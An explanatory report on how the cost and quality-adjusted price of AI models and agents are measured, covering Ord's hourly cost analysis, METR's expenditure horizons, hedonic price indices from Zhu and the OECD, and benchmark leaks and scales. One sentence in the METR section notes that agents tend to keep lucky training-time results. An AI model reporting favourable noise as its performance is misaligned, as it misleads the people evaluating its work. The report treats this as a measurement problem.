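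In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the hourly cost of AI agents. He takes the longest task an agent completes half the time and divides the cost of attempting it by the hours a person would need. If agents do tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, the hourly cost stays level, and they remain as competitive with people as before. If the hourly cost rises, part of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from higher spending.

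METR runs agents well past the point where their performance levels off, so Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each agent reaches at each level of spending instead of METR's total spending. He drew lines of constant hourly cost on the chart and found each agent's cheapest hourly rate, which he calls its sweet spot. He also marked where each curve begins to level off, which he defined as the point where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

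The sweet spots ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a person. The agents cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to level off, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, roughly $240 instead of $10. These agent costs are per attempt, and half the attempts fail.

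Models with longer horizons generally had higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but he reads the numbers off a chart with few models and does not plot cost against release date. He also suspects that METR's cost estimates for the OpenAI models were several times too high, and the most alarming figures are for those models.

Epoch AI replied that the comparison included only models that were state of the art at release, so it could not show how quickly their abilities became cheaper. In Epoch AI's example, if prices fall tenfold a year, an agent that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000 can do it for $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. If prices fall fivefold a year, the cost after two years is still $2,000. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained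 to imitate larger ones, and that very small models may never become good general agents, so the price decline could slow.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Ord also expects costs to come down after a wait. On Epoch AI's range of five- to tenfold a year, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months. Affordable ability grows more slowly than the record if that wait keeps getting longer. Suppose the record's hourly cost triples every year, while the price of any fixed ability falls tenfold a year. If today's record matches the human price, it is affordable at once. Next year's record costs three times the human price and takes about six months to become affordable, and the following year's costs nine times as much and takes more than eleven months. Affordable ability would then grow at about two-thirds of the record's speed. If the record's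 hourly cost stays level, the wait stays constant and both grow at the same speed.

Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, with the point that even the initial costs have to be compared with the cost of people doing the same work. Longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. Progress driven by spending is worrying only if agents cost a growing share of what people would cost, because an agent stops being worth using once that share rises much above 100%.

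Measuring time horizons with spending capped at a fixed share of the human cost would test this more directly than comparing different models' curves. If a person costs $120 an hour, a cap of one quarter would allow an agent $30 for each hour the person would need. If horizons grew as fast under that cap as without it, higher spending could not explain their growth. The last gains in each new record, made near an agent's limit, might still be getting more expensive, but a company that wants to use agents would care mostly about the capped trend.

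### Expenditure horizons

METR's expenditure horizon measures the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as people. METR (2026) tried it in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time on eight Nvidia chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated what it costs to pay people to make training 1% faster. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each contribution, and scaled the estimates up by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' own figures. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

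It then gave agents 32 chips and up to $10,000 each, including the cost of the chips, and started them from a record set in March 2026. It reran their best solutions more than 40 times, because training times vary by chance and agents tend to keep lucky results. After these reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no speedup. Four other runs had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5%.

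A second run after the first $3,300 may not double the gain because, according to METR, agents find only certain kinds of improvement, mostly small adjustments to settings, and run out of them. For the same reason, an agent does worse if it starts from work that other agents have already improved. A fair comparison of generations therefore needs the same starting point for every model, but if that starting point is old, newer models may have seen the later records in training.

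The horizon also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost gives the speedup at which the agent and the human cost the same. For Opus 4.8 this is 0.12%, 1.3% and 1.4%. The speedup is nearly the same in the last two rows, where the agent's curve is flat, although the horizon more than quadruples. As in the GPQA Diamond regressions, the performance gain is less sensitive to the assumptions than the dollar amount is. The last horizon for Opus 4.8 also exceeds the $10,000 budget for a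 run, so it depends on extrapolating the agent's curve beyond the data.

METR suggests that the saving from using an agent reflects its economic value better than the horizon does. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speedup for $1,000 and needs $3,300 to reach 1.32%. People would charge $2,500 for the 1% speedup, so stopping there saves $1,500. They would charge $3,300 for 1.32%, so continuing to that point saves nothing. A sensible buyer would stop paying the agent early and spend the rest of the budget on people. METR prefers to report the horizon because it is easier to explain and to estimate.

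Cheaper tokens would not have changed these results much, because experiments on the chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At 80%, a tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total cost by only 18%. Newer models might do better by wasting less of the budget. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

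## Building a price index that adjusts for quality

Threshold studies, budget caps and expenditure horizons all follow selected models, but a government statistician who wants to know how much AI a country buys has to cover the whole market. If customers spend $100 million on language models one year and $200 million the next, they may have bought twice as much at the same prices, or far more at lower prices. To find out, the statistician divides spending by a price index, which tracks the average price of a class of products over time. This works only if the index excludes the part of any price difference that is due to quality.

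### Three models in a toy market

Suppose a company releases three models in one year, each a step better than the last on some scale of quality, and keeps all of them on sale at these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Quality | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10.00 | $9.90 | $9.80 |
| B | 2 | | $9.70 | $9.60 |
| C | 3 | | | $9.50 |

A matched-model index compares each model's price only with the same model's earlier price. From January to May it covers only A, which falls 1%. From May to September it covers A and B, which also fall about 1% each, so the index drops from 100 to 98 over the whole period. The arrivals of B and C don't change the index because neither model has an earlier price to compare. Yet a customer who always used the newest model paid 5% less in September than in January for a model two steps better.

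A hedonic index counts that improvement by estimating what buyers pay for quality. The analyst collects the prices of many models over several months and fits

ln(p) = α + β·θ + δₜ

Here p is a model's price, θ is its quality, α is a constant, and δₜ is a separate constant for each month t. The price gradient β is the rise in log price for each additional unit of quality among models on sale at the same time. The change in δₜ from one month to the next is the change in price at constant quality.

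Suppose other models on sale show a gradient of 0.5, so each step of quality raises the price by 65%. A model as good as B would have cost $16.49 in January. B costs $9.70 in May, so the price of that quality has fallen 41%. A model as good as C would have cost $27.18 in January, and C costs $9.50 in September, a fall of 65%, compared with 2% in the matched-model index.

The regression can't do this without the other models. If A, B and C were the whole market, the better models would be slightly cheaper than the worse ones in both May and September. The estimated gradient would be just below zero, and the hedonic index would also fall about 2%. The method needs a market where better models cost more at any one time. AI sellers create this pattern by offering expensive flagships alongside cheap small models, but old models still listed at their launch prices weaken it.

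### Computer chips and sticky prices

Economists had already run into this problem with microprocessors. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, studied Intel's price lists for desktop chips from 2000 to 2013. In the US Producer Price Index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates for these chips by matching models, prices had almost stopped falling by the end of that period, though the chips were still getting much faster.

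The explanation lay in how Intel priced its older chips. Every chip introduced in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year. For chips introduced between 2004 and 2009 the share was about 60%, and for later ones it was about 20%. Byrne and colleagues compared the official index with hedonic indices that used different data. The table gives the average fall per year:

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
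|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic, performance tests, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic, performance tests, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The matched-model index fell as fast as the hedonic indices while Intel kept cutting the prices of old chips. After Intel stopped, only the hedonic indices reflected the improvement in new chips. Over the four years from 2009, a chip of constant quality that started at $100 would have ended at $78 according to the official index and $11 according to the index that Byrne and colleagues preferred.

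They preferred first-year prices because a flat list price for an old chip is hard to interpret. Intel may have given large customers unpublished discounts, or it may have kept the price up and sold very few chips. In both cases the posted price is higher than what most buyers paid for that quality, so using it makes the measured price decline too slow. Intel did not release the sales figures needed to decide how much weight to give each price.

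The last row of the table shows why the measure of quality matters. Clock speed, a standard technical feature, stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat. Intel improved performance in other ways, which the regression on technical features mostly missed. An index of AI prices that measured models by size could miss improvements in the same way.

AI companies also seldom change the price of a model already on sale, so a matched-model index of AI prices has little to record.

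### Zhu's index

Zhu applied the hedonic method to language models, matching 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores. Most of the 3,208 models with prices had no usable scores, so the regression covers only the 500 that had both. Each model's quality is its position on a capability scale, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks and measured in standard deviations.

Zhu fits the regression to 13 months of data at a time, keeps only the price change in the last month, then moves the window forward a month and repeats. Linking these monthly changes gives the index. This method lets the price gradient change over time. A model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much in the earliest window and about 1.6 times as much in the latest.

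From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell at a log rate of 0.07 a year, or 7%. The hedonic index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year, or 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89 (10% to 59%). On the central estimate, using only matched models would have missed 86% of the log decline.

The hedonic index falls faster than the matched-model index in every version below, but the size of the gap is less certain. Weighting input and output tokens equally gives a rate of 0.44, a ten-to-one weighting gives 0.57, and comparing models only with others from the same provider gives 0.60. The rate also ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on how errors in the capability scale are treated and which benchmarks link the scale.

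These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. An earlier version reported a rate of 0.73 because its data ran through August 2026, when the source of Zhu's prices changed. Of the 295 listings in July's data, only nine appeared under the same label in August, so the regression treated nearly all of August's listings as new. But 203 models had prices in both months, counting those whose labels changed, and their median price change was zero. The two published rates imply that the index fell by about a third in August alone, a drop that came from the new data source.

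Zhu dropped August after seeing the result, although a rule Zhu had set in advance required keeping it. Such a change is normally a reason for suspicion, but this one made the headline finding smaller, and the paper reports the index both with and without August.

### Splitting the fall into price and quality

The hedonic index can fall because list prices drop or because the models on sale get better, and a short derivation separates the two. A regression with its own constant for every month fits each month's average exactly, since the errors within a month add up to zero. So in any month

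mean log price = α + β·(mean capability) + δₜ

Subtracting the previous month's equation gives

δₜ − δₜ₋₁ = (change in mean log price) − β·(change in mean capability)

The left side is the movement of the index. The first part of the right side is the price term, and the rest, including the minus sign, is the quality term. Added up over Zhu's period and expressed per year, they are

−0.51 = 0.07 − 0.58

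The average list price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year (0.07 in logs), so the whole fall in the quality-adjusted price came from better models.

Readers can check the quality term roughly by hand. Mean capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over eighteen months, and the median price gradient was 0.56. Their product is 0.82, or 0.55 a year. This is slightly below 0.58 because Zhu values each month's gain at the gradient for that month's window.

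The average price rose 7% a year even though the typical model's own price fell 7% a year, because new models were, on average, more expensive than those they joined or replaced. A seller can lower the price of a given capability by launching a better, more expensive model, even if it leaves its old models alone.

The quality term depends on how much capability improves and on what buyers pay for capability. If better models had sold for the same price as worse ones, β would have been zero and the index would have risen 7% a year, however fast the models improved. The gradient fell by almost half between the first window and the last, so the same gain in capability lowered the index by less in 2026 than in early 2025.

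An alternative is to divide the price by a measure of capability. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a framework for including AI in national economic accounts. At a given market price, doubling measured capability halves the adjusted price, regardless of how much buyers value the improvement. If the models in the toy market had capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, the price per unit of capability would fall from $10 to about $2.38, or 76%.

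A benchmark scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every capability, so that the models stand at 2, 3 and 5, leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but the price per unit now falls from $5 to $1.90, or 62%. A hedonic index is unaffected by this shift because it uses only the differences between models. Those differences still have to be right, which is hard to ensure when the scale is built from benchmark scores.

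### Steps in 2025, then seven flat months

Zhu's index did not decline steadily. Three months account for 63% of the fall:

| Month | Change in log index | Share of total fall | New arrivals with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | 20% | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | 14% | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | 29% | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

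In each of these months, the listings already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002. When Zhu removed September's new releases and refitted the regression, that month's fall disappeared. Removing May's new releases eliminated 86% of May's fall.

February is less clear. Eight of the fifteen models added that month were older ones that the price data had only just begun to cover, and removing the seven new releases took away 57% of the movement. Part of the movement may therefore come from changes in the data's coverage. Starting the series a month later, to exclude February's movement, lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

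From January to December 2025 the index fell by 0.81 in logs, or 56%. From then until July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28. That interval is consistent with a continuing fall of up to about 28% a year or a substantial rise. The rate of 0.51 averages a year of steep falls with seven months of no clear movement, so it describes neither period well.

A matched-model index would record OpenAI's 80% price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna in full, because Luna was on sale before and after the cut. The cut probably came too late in July 2026 to affect Zhu's data. The gap between the two methods therefore depends on how sellers change prices, as it did with Intel, and could narrow if they cut existing models' prices more often.

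### Models that nobody buys

Zhu's index gives every listing the same weight because public sources do not show how much customers spent on each model over the whole period. Suppose five equally capable models cost $10 each, and a sixth, just as good, arrives at $1. The lowest price for that capability has fallen 90%, but the geometric average across the six listings has fallen only 32%, to $6.81. What customers pay falls 90% if they all switch to the new model and stays the same if none do. A statistical agency would use spending weights to measure the actual change, which unweighted data cannot show.

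Zhu had 2025 usage figures from the OpenRouter marketplace for 56 models. An unweighted hedonic index of those models fell at a log rate of 1.94, or about sevenfold a year. Weighting the models by their share of tokens raised the rate to 3.07, or about 22-fold a year, with an interval from about 5-fold to 58-fold. The matched-model index of the same models rose over that year.

This suggests that the unweighted index understates the fall in what customers paid, but it doesn't show by how much. Token shares exaggerate the importance of cheap models, since a dollar buys twenty times as many tokens at 50 cents per million as at $10. An official index would use shares of spending, which would give cheap models less weight. OpenRouter also makes it easy to change models, so its customers probably switch to cheaper ones more readily than a company with a single supplier does.

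### The price of a completed task

All these indices track the price of tokens. Zhu also tried to build one for the price of a completed task, multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a standard set of tests. Three versions, which cover different months, gave three answers:

| Version | Starting month | Yearly change in logs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
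| One regression for all months | April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| Thirteen-month windows | March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Every interval includes zero. The top row's interval runs from a 46% yearly fall to a fourfold yearly rise, so the data do not show whether tasks became cheaper or more expensive.

The main reason is that mid-2026 token counts are used for every earlier month, so a model's estimated cost per task can change only when its token price does. The third version also has only four monthly movements, because the first one requires a full thirteen-month window.

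The November version of the paper withdraws the earlier version's result on the price of a task. The new analysis also does not contradict Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models that were on their cost frontier during the period. Testing their rate with a hedonic index would require monthly token counts for many more models.

### Why other studies find faster declines

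A log rate of 0.51 makes tokens about 1.7 times cheaper a year at constant quality. Studies of the cost of a given score found rates of roughly 5- to 13-fold. Zhu's own data help to explain the gap:

| Measure | Unit priced | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
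| Zhu, hedonic index, 2025 only | Tokens | January to December 2025 | 2.4 |
| Zhu, cheapest capable model | Tokens | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Zhu, 56 OpenRouter models, unweighted | Tokens | 2025 | 7 |
| Zhu, the same models weighted by use | Tokens | 2025 | 22 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7 to 11.7 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Tasks on a simulated budget | From 2023 to 2026 | 13 |

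The estimates cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, so they include the three big steps in Zhu's index and none of the flat months. Restricting Zhu's index to 2025 raises its rate from 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold, which closes only a small part of the gap. Emberson and Roodman go back to 2023, when the price of matching GPT-4 was falling very fast.

**Coverage.** Zhu's main index includes every benchmarked model on sale, while the other two studies follow the best deals. The example of the six models showed that this difference should matter a great deal. But when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed capability threshold, the price fell just 1.6-fold a year with the threshold at the median of the January 2025 models and 2.3-fold a year at the 75th percentile. The second figure is shaky because small errors in estimated capability change which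 models meet the threshold.

The cheapest-model figures may be low because the capability thresholds were low. In January 2025, sellers already offered 14 models above the median and seven above the 75th percentile, so these capability levels were past the period just after launch, when prices usually fall fastest. This wouldn't fully explain the low figures, because Emberson and Roodman found that prices fell about fivefold a year even for scores that were two years old.

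The remaining difference is probably due largely to the number of tokens used. GPT-5.2, for example, cost more per token than o4-mini but reached the same FrontierMath score for less money. A token index records the higher price and offsets it only by the value of GPT-5.2's greater capability, not by the savings from using fewer tokens. The choice between pricing tokens and pricing tasks probably matters more in Zhu's data than in Epoch AI's earlier data, which left out reasoning models. A reliable per-task index would test this explanation, but Zhu's is too imprecise.

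The results for the 56 OpenRouter models show that a token index can also reach sevenfold or more, so the choice of models and weights matters a great deal. But those estimates come from one marketplace in one year, and a small sample can easily produce an extreme rate when prices change in large steps.

The 5- to 13-fold range is more relevant to a customer who cares about one kind of task and is willing to switch models. It would be a poor deflator for national spending, because it assumes that every customer always takes the cheapest option. Zhu's unweighted index is flawed in a different way, because it gives a little-used old model the same weight as a popular new one. The decline in what customers actually paid for a given capability probably lies between the two.

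### Official statistics

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also has a quality-adjusted price index. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) report in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that it fell by about 80% on average in two years. According to Zhu, that figure covers March 2023 to January 2025 and includes models for images and sound as well as text. An 80% fall over that period is equivalent to a 2.4-fold fall each year, or an annual log rate of 0.88.

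The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that quality-adjusted prices for text models alone fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is a log rate of about 0.72 per year, meaning prices roughly halved each year. This figure and the previous one cover different products, so they are not good evidence of a slowdown. Both are within the range of Zhu's estimates and well below the rates in the threshold studies. The agreement with Zhu is weaker support than it seems, since the OECD's and Zhu's indices both depend heavily on data from Artificial Analysis.

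The OECD's method differs from Zhu's in several ways. Where several companies host a model, the OECD averages their prices, while Zhu follows one sales channel for each provider. The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the database behind the index, also describes an adjustment for hidden reasoning tokens:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The note defines the coefficient as visible output tokens divided by all output tokens, which looks like a mistake. If GPT-5.2, priced at $1.75 for input and $14 for output, generates 500 visible tokens and 2,500 reasoning tokens, the customer pays for six times as many output tokens as are visible. But the coefficient as defined is one-sixth, which lowers the blended price from $4.81 to $1.90. The OECD presumably intended the inverse, which gives $22.31. If the index uses the published formula, it makes reasoning models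 look far too cheap.

The OECD's brief also warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise while the index falls, because agents consume many more tokens per task.

No official price index yet captures the fall in the price of AI, according to Bontadini and colleagues. The BLS prices software in the US consumer price index by matching models, with no hedonic adjustment, according to Zhu. In 2023, Sawyer and O'Bryan tried hedonic regressions for the producer price index of cloud computing and presented them as an exploration of what the bureau might do later. In 2026, Makridis and Brynjolfsson proposed experimental software price indices that use AI benchmark scores to adjust for quality.

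The choice of index can change the story completely. Return to the customers whose spending doubles from $100 million to $200 million in a year:

| Price index | Price at the end of the year (start = 100) | Growth in quantity bought |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model, log rate 0.07 | 93 | 2.1 times |
| Hedonic, log rate 0.51 | 60 | 3.3 times |
| Cheapest route, 13-fold | 7.7 | 26 times |

These differences would have a much smaller effect on measured GDP. Businesses buy most model access of this kind to make other products, and GDP counts only final products, so a better index would mainly change how statisticians divide output and productivity growth between AI companies and their customers. Byrne and colleagues made the same point about chips, which enter GDP directly only through net exports. The effect would be larger if national accounts treated more AI spending as investment, which counts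 as final output. Bontadini and colleagues argue that the accounts already wrongly treat some cloud spending as a running cost when it builds up a company's productive capacity.

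## Checking the scale that capability is measured on

Zhu's index and the threshold studies all use benchmark scores to judge which models are better, so faults in the scores carry over into the price trend. Rescaling the scores does not change the result of a constant-capability comparison, which depends only on which models reach the threshold. A constant-price comparison reports a distance, such as 12 points or half a logit, so its result depends on the spacing between scores. A hedonic index uses that spacing twice, to estimate what buyers pay for capability and to work out how much the models on sale have improved.

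Suppose a company sells a budget model at $1 and a flagship at $4, and a year later replaces both with better models at the same prices. Two analysts agree on the order of the four models but place them at different distances:

| Model | Price | Position on the first scale | Position on the second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old budget | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| New budget | $1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Old flagship | $4 | 1 | 2 |
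| New flagship | $4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Average capability rises by 0.9 on both scales. On the first scale, one step of capability separates the $1 model from the $4 model, so the price gradient is ln(4), or 1.39. The hedonic index falls by 1.39 × 0.9 = 1.25 in logs, or 71%. On the second scale, two steps separate the same two prices, so the gradient halves to 0.69 and the index falls by 46%. A threshold study gives a 75% fall on either scale, because the cheapest model at least as good as the new budget model cost $4 in the first year and $1 in the second.

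### The benchmarks that link old models to new ones

Zhu tested how much the index depends on this spacing. No benchmark has scores for every model, so ten linking benchmarks connect the older models to the newer ones. Each had at least ten scores for models released on either side of July 1, 2024, and still distinguished the later models from one another. Zhu placed these ten on the scale first, then fitted the other 54 benchmarks around them, so an error in the ten affects the whole scale.

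The scale assumes that two equally capable models have the same expected score on a benchmark, regardless of when they were released. Leaked test questions would break this assumption, because a model trained on them scores higher than its general ability warrants. Zhu's preferred test compares models from before and after a benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have been trained on its questions. This test was impossible for seven of the ten benchmarks because nearly every model in the data came out after they were published.

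Zhu therefore also compared models by year of release, adjusting for scores that bunch up near 100%. One of the ten benchmarks had too few recent scores. Six of the other nine behaved differently for later models: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and three older tests of common sense and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, which is unrelated to ARC-AGI).

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The ranking of the 496 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two orders, where 1 would mean they were identical. The index changed a great deal:

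| Treatment of error in capability | Yearly log rate, all ten | Yearly log rate, without the six | Median price gradient, all ten | Median price gradient, without the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Shrink uncertain estimates | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Draw random plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The rows differ in how they handle uncertainty about each model's capability, which Zhu can only estimate. The first treats the estimate as exact. The second pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that arrived in the same month. The third, which Zhu chose in advance for the main result, repeats the calculation with 20 random draws from each model's range of possible capabilities. Those draws ignore prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability and makes the index change more slowly.

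As in the four-model example, the change came through the price gradient. On the first treatment, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten benchmarks and 1.55 without the six. Removing the six halved the gradient, so nearly the same improvement counted for about half as much in the index. Removing benchmarks could also have flattened the gradient by making the capability estimates noisier, but enough noise to halve it would have scrambled the ranking too.

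Removing the six benchmarks also reverses the trend in the gradient. With all ten benchmarks, the gradient fell from 1.24 in the earliest window to 0.63 in the latest, which would mean the extra price of a better model had shrunk. Without the six, it rose from 0.27 to 0.49. The finding that a gain in capability lowered the index by less in 2026 than in early 2025 therefore depends on which benchmarks Zhu keeps.

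The effect is less certain on the main treatment, where the rate falls by 0.17 with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so the difference could be chance. Another of Zhu's checks suggests that the number of linking benchmarks is not what matters. A stricter selection rule, requiring 20 scores on each side of the date, leaves only four benchmarks, but the rate barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.48 on a slightly larger sample. Those four include GPQA Diamond and MMLU, both among the six suspect benchmarks.

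### Why the audit cannot prove a leak

Models from different years differ in much more than their exposure to test questions, since developers also changed their training methods and introduced reasoning models. Zhu's test checks for a difference in either direction, so it would also detect a benchmark that was harder for later models than their other scores suggest.

If leaked questions had simply inflated the scores of newer models, removing the suspect benchmarks should have reduced the measured gain in capability. Zhu found that it rose slightly instead. This is only weak evidence against a leak, because each version of the scale uses its own standard deviation as its unit.

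Differences in how the scores were obtained are another possible explanation. Five of the ten linking benchmarks have scores mainly from the models' developers, and all five are among the six suspects. Of the four testable benchmarks with mostly independent scores, only GPQA Diamond is a suspect. Developers may use different instructions or give a model several tries. On GPQA Diamond, at least, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own results and the scores that developers reported for leading models. GPT-5 scored 85.7% in OpenAI's test and 84.5% in Epoch AI's, which had a standard error of 2.2 points. This comparison can't rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would score well whoever ran the test.

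Guessing might also affect the results on all five multiple-choice tests among the ten. Zhu's equation has no term for lucky guesses, which raise the scores of weak early models most. Zhu's adjustment for scores bunching near 100% may remove part of this effect.

The four remaining benchmarks are not clearly sound either. All three that Zhu could compare before and after publication showed a difference, and scores on two of the four are close to the maximum. The rates of 0.34 to 0.38 show how much the result depends on six benchmarks that Zhu has reason to doubt, and are therefore not corrected estimates.

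### Leaks, practice and private tests

A small leak of test answers can greatly affect the results of the threshold method. Suppose a cheap model would score 50% without the leak but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions. It then scores 55%, because it gets 10 points from memory and half of the remaining 90. On GPQA Diamond this would take it past both the 50% and the 53% thresholds. Epoch AI's fitted price falls at those thresholds were 47-fold and 870-fold a year. The record price would drop, though the model had become no more useful. The effect would be smaller if the leak helped the expensive first model just as much.

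A developer can also raise a score without a leak by training a model on exercises that resemble the test, as OpenAI did with o3 before ARC-AGI. The model may have learned a real skill, but the score overstates how well it does on other work. Stanford AIMS Lab lists such training alongside leaks, ceilings, faulty testing procedures and tasks that a model can pass without doing the work. It also argues that a public benchmark can be good enough for following research but a poor basis for deciding what to buy.

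Private tests help because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 report in which the organisation gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest values on Epoch AI's capability scale. An analyst therefore could not have inferred the models' fitness for this work from their rank. The result does not show that their public scores were inflated, because the standard was absolute and the tasks were different.

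Private tests have weaknesses too. Outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes, and the questions become less private with use because testers usually have to send them to a seller's computers every time they test a model.

### Guessing, wrong answers and ceilings

Even an honest score may need adjusting before an analyst can compare distances. The usual correction for guessing is

score above chance = (s − c) / (1 − c)

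where s is the share of questions right and c is the share that guessing would get right. In Emberson and Roodman's example, where 75% on their scale is 81.25% of questions right, c is 25%. Someone who took that 75% for the plain share of right answers would set the threshold more than six points too low.

Epoch AI applies this correction when it builds the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability scale that combines 59 benchmarks. It makes little difference near the top but a lot near the bottom:

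| GPQA Diamond score | Above chance | Logit of the score | Logit above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 11% | −0.71 | −2.13 |
| 56% | 41% | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| 81.25% | 75% | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 93% | 2.94 | 2.64 |

The rise from GPT-4's 33% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56% is 0.95 logits without the correction and 1.78 with it, while the rise from 81.25% to 95% is about 1.5 either way. The correction thus makes early progress look much faster compared with later progress. It also magnifies errors. An error of up to 3 points in either direction around 33% can put the corrected logit anywhere from −2.64 to −1.76.

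Some benchmarks have wrong answers in their answer keys. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the three lower tiers of the original version of FrontierMath at 43%, and rescales scores so that the highest possible score is 100%. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 both scored 27%, which becomes about 47%. The correction changes both scores equally, so the models' cost ratio stays the same, but their score in logits rises from −0.99 to −0.11.

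Epoch AI also uses each model's highest score across its effort settings. This suits a frontier comparison, but pairing that score with the cost of a low-effort run would make the model look cheaper for its capability than it is.

Ceilings cause a different problem. Zhu counts a benchmark as saturated once half of the most capable tenth of models score within 5 points of 100%. By that rule, three of the 64 benchmarks had saturated: HellaSwag in 2023, MATH Level 5 in 2025 and OTIS Mock AIME in 2026. With a margin of 2 points, one benchmark had saturated, and with 10 points, six had.

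GPQA Diamond is not on Zhu's list, but it is getting close. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, doctoral-level experts score 65%. GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% at one effort setting and 96.1% at a higher one, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions. Chance alone gives a single run a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too large to separate the three results. Yet the logit gap between 95.3% and 96.3% is 0.25, the same as between 50% and 56%. A regression in logits therefore gives two questions at the top of the scale as much weight as twelve in the middle.

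### The unit of progress

A constant-price comparison can also change its verdict with the unit. METR describes a measure of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. It rises by 1 each time errors become ten times rarer, and counts the nines in a score, so 90% is 1, 99% is 2 and 99.9% is 3. Here are four gains in three units:

| Gain at a constant price | Percentage points | Logits | Tenfold cuts in errors |
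|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 10 | 1.21 | 0.05 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.31 | 1.00 |

In percentage points, the second gain is the largest and the last is the smallest, but in the other two units the last is the largest. None of these rankings is wrong. Percentage points suit a buyer for whom every error costs the same to fix, since the saving is proportional to the number of errors avoided. A buyer who needs many steps to go right in a row should count errors in orders of magnitude. If each step fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a model has about an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If each step fails 0.1% of the time, it has the same chance of finishing 693. It is harder to name a buyer for whom logits are the right unit.

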